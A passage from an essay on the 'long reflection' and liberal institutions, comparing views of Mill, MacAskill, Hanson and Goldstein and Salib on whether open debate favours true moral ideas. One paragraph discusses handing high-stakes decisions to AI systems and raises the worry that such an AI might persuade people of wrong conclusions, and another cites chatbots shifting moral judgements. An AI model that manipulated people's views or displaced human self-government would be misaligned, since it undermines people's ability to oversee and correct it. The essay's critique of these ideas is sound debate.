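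Mill's sphere also needs police and courts, but only to stop people from harming or silencing one another, which existing governments already do to some extent. What viatopia needs depends on how its supporters would achieve goals such as a very low risk of catastrophe, which might require a powerful international authority.

### When the better persuader wins

Mill, Ord and MacAskill all rely on debate to improve people's views. Goldstein and Salib give one reason to expect that it will. A person who wants to avoid unwelcome moral truths can retreat to the desert, but he may die there without followers. If he goes out to convert others, he risks hearing an argument that converts him. They add that, for this to work, open exchange must favour what is true over what merely spreads well.

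It is not obvious that open debate favours better moral ideas. Eugenics spread widely among people who were free to criticise it. A commenter on Hanson's 2021 article worries that a long reflection would end with the most infectious ideas dominant, and more time could make this worse by giving those ideas longer to evolve. *The Long (Self-)Correction* objects to the assumption that people's main problem is too little time to think. People may reason in unsafe ways, and a thousand years of discussion could then repeat the same errors. Chatbots have also shifted people's moral judgements for at least two weeks, which suggests that a skilled persuader doesn't need a better argument.

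Rules of debate could help, such as punishing deception, giving people time to reconsider, and making sure that those affected by a proposal get a hearing. But someone would have to decide which persuasion is unfair, and that person would have much of the power that Mill wanted to keep from censors. A rule against lying about a vaccine is also easier to enforce than a rule against showing a moving film about a slaughterhouse.

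*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) proposes giving most high-stakes decisions to AI systems whose values change as they reflect, once people have aligned and tested them. Goldstein and Salib raise a difficulty for any such plan. An AI system might do the equivalent of millions of years of thinking in an hour and reach a conclusion that most people find repugnant. If people had to obey the AI, they would no longer govern themselves. If it had to persuade them, it might fail even if it was right, or be persuasive enough to succeed when it was wrong.

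### Where the sides agree

Critics and supporters of the long reflection agree on a good deal. MacAskill wants to preserve a variety of cultures and political systems, and Reason notes that he supports free speech, fairly free migration and perhaps charter cities, which would try out their own laws. Hanson also wants more experiments with institutions, and he accepts that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time before an especially important decision. Goldstein and Salib rely on elections, separated powers and individual rights to stop any institution from becoming dominant. All of them prefer reversible arrangements and more than one centre of power, and MacAskill and Hanson both see a case for some delay before an irreversible choice.

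MacAskill and Hanson disagree about who should enforce this. MacAskill argues that a society can outgrow its rivals without being morally better, and suggests that international norms might stop any one country from becoming too populous, much as competition law stops a company from dominating a market. Hanson fears the regulator more than the competition. Both dangers are real, and the choice depends partly on whether a dominant country or a dominant regulator seems easier to escape.

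MacAskill also disagrees with Goldstein and Salib about what counts as an irreversible choice. He thinks the first settlers of space might keep whatever they seize indefinitely, so he would delay settlement. Goldstein and Salib would give out clear property rights, even to whoever arrives first, because later trade can move resources to people who will make better use of them. But trade does little for people who have nothing to sell, and nothing for animals. Goldstein and Salib say their case for liberalism does not depend much on moral progress, because markets give even selfish people more of what they want. They accept that fixed values would be more worrying if welfare consists of something other than getting what one wants. If people want cheap meat and are wrong to ignore the suffering of chickens and pigs, an efficient market will still supply the meat wherever they settle.
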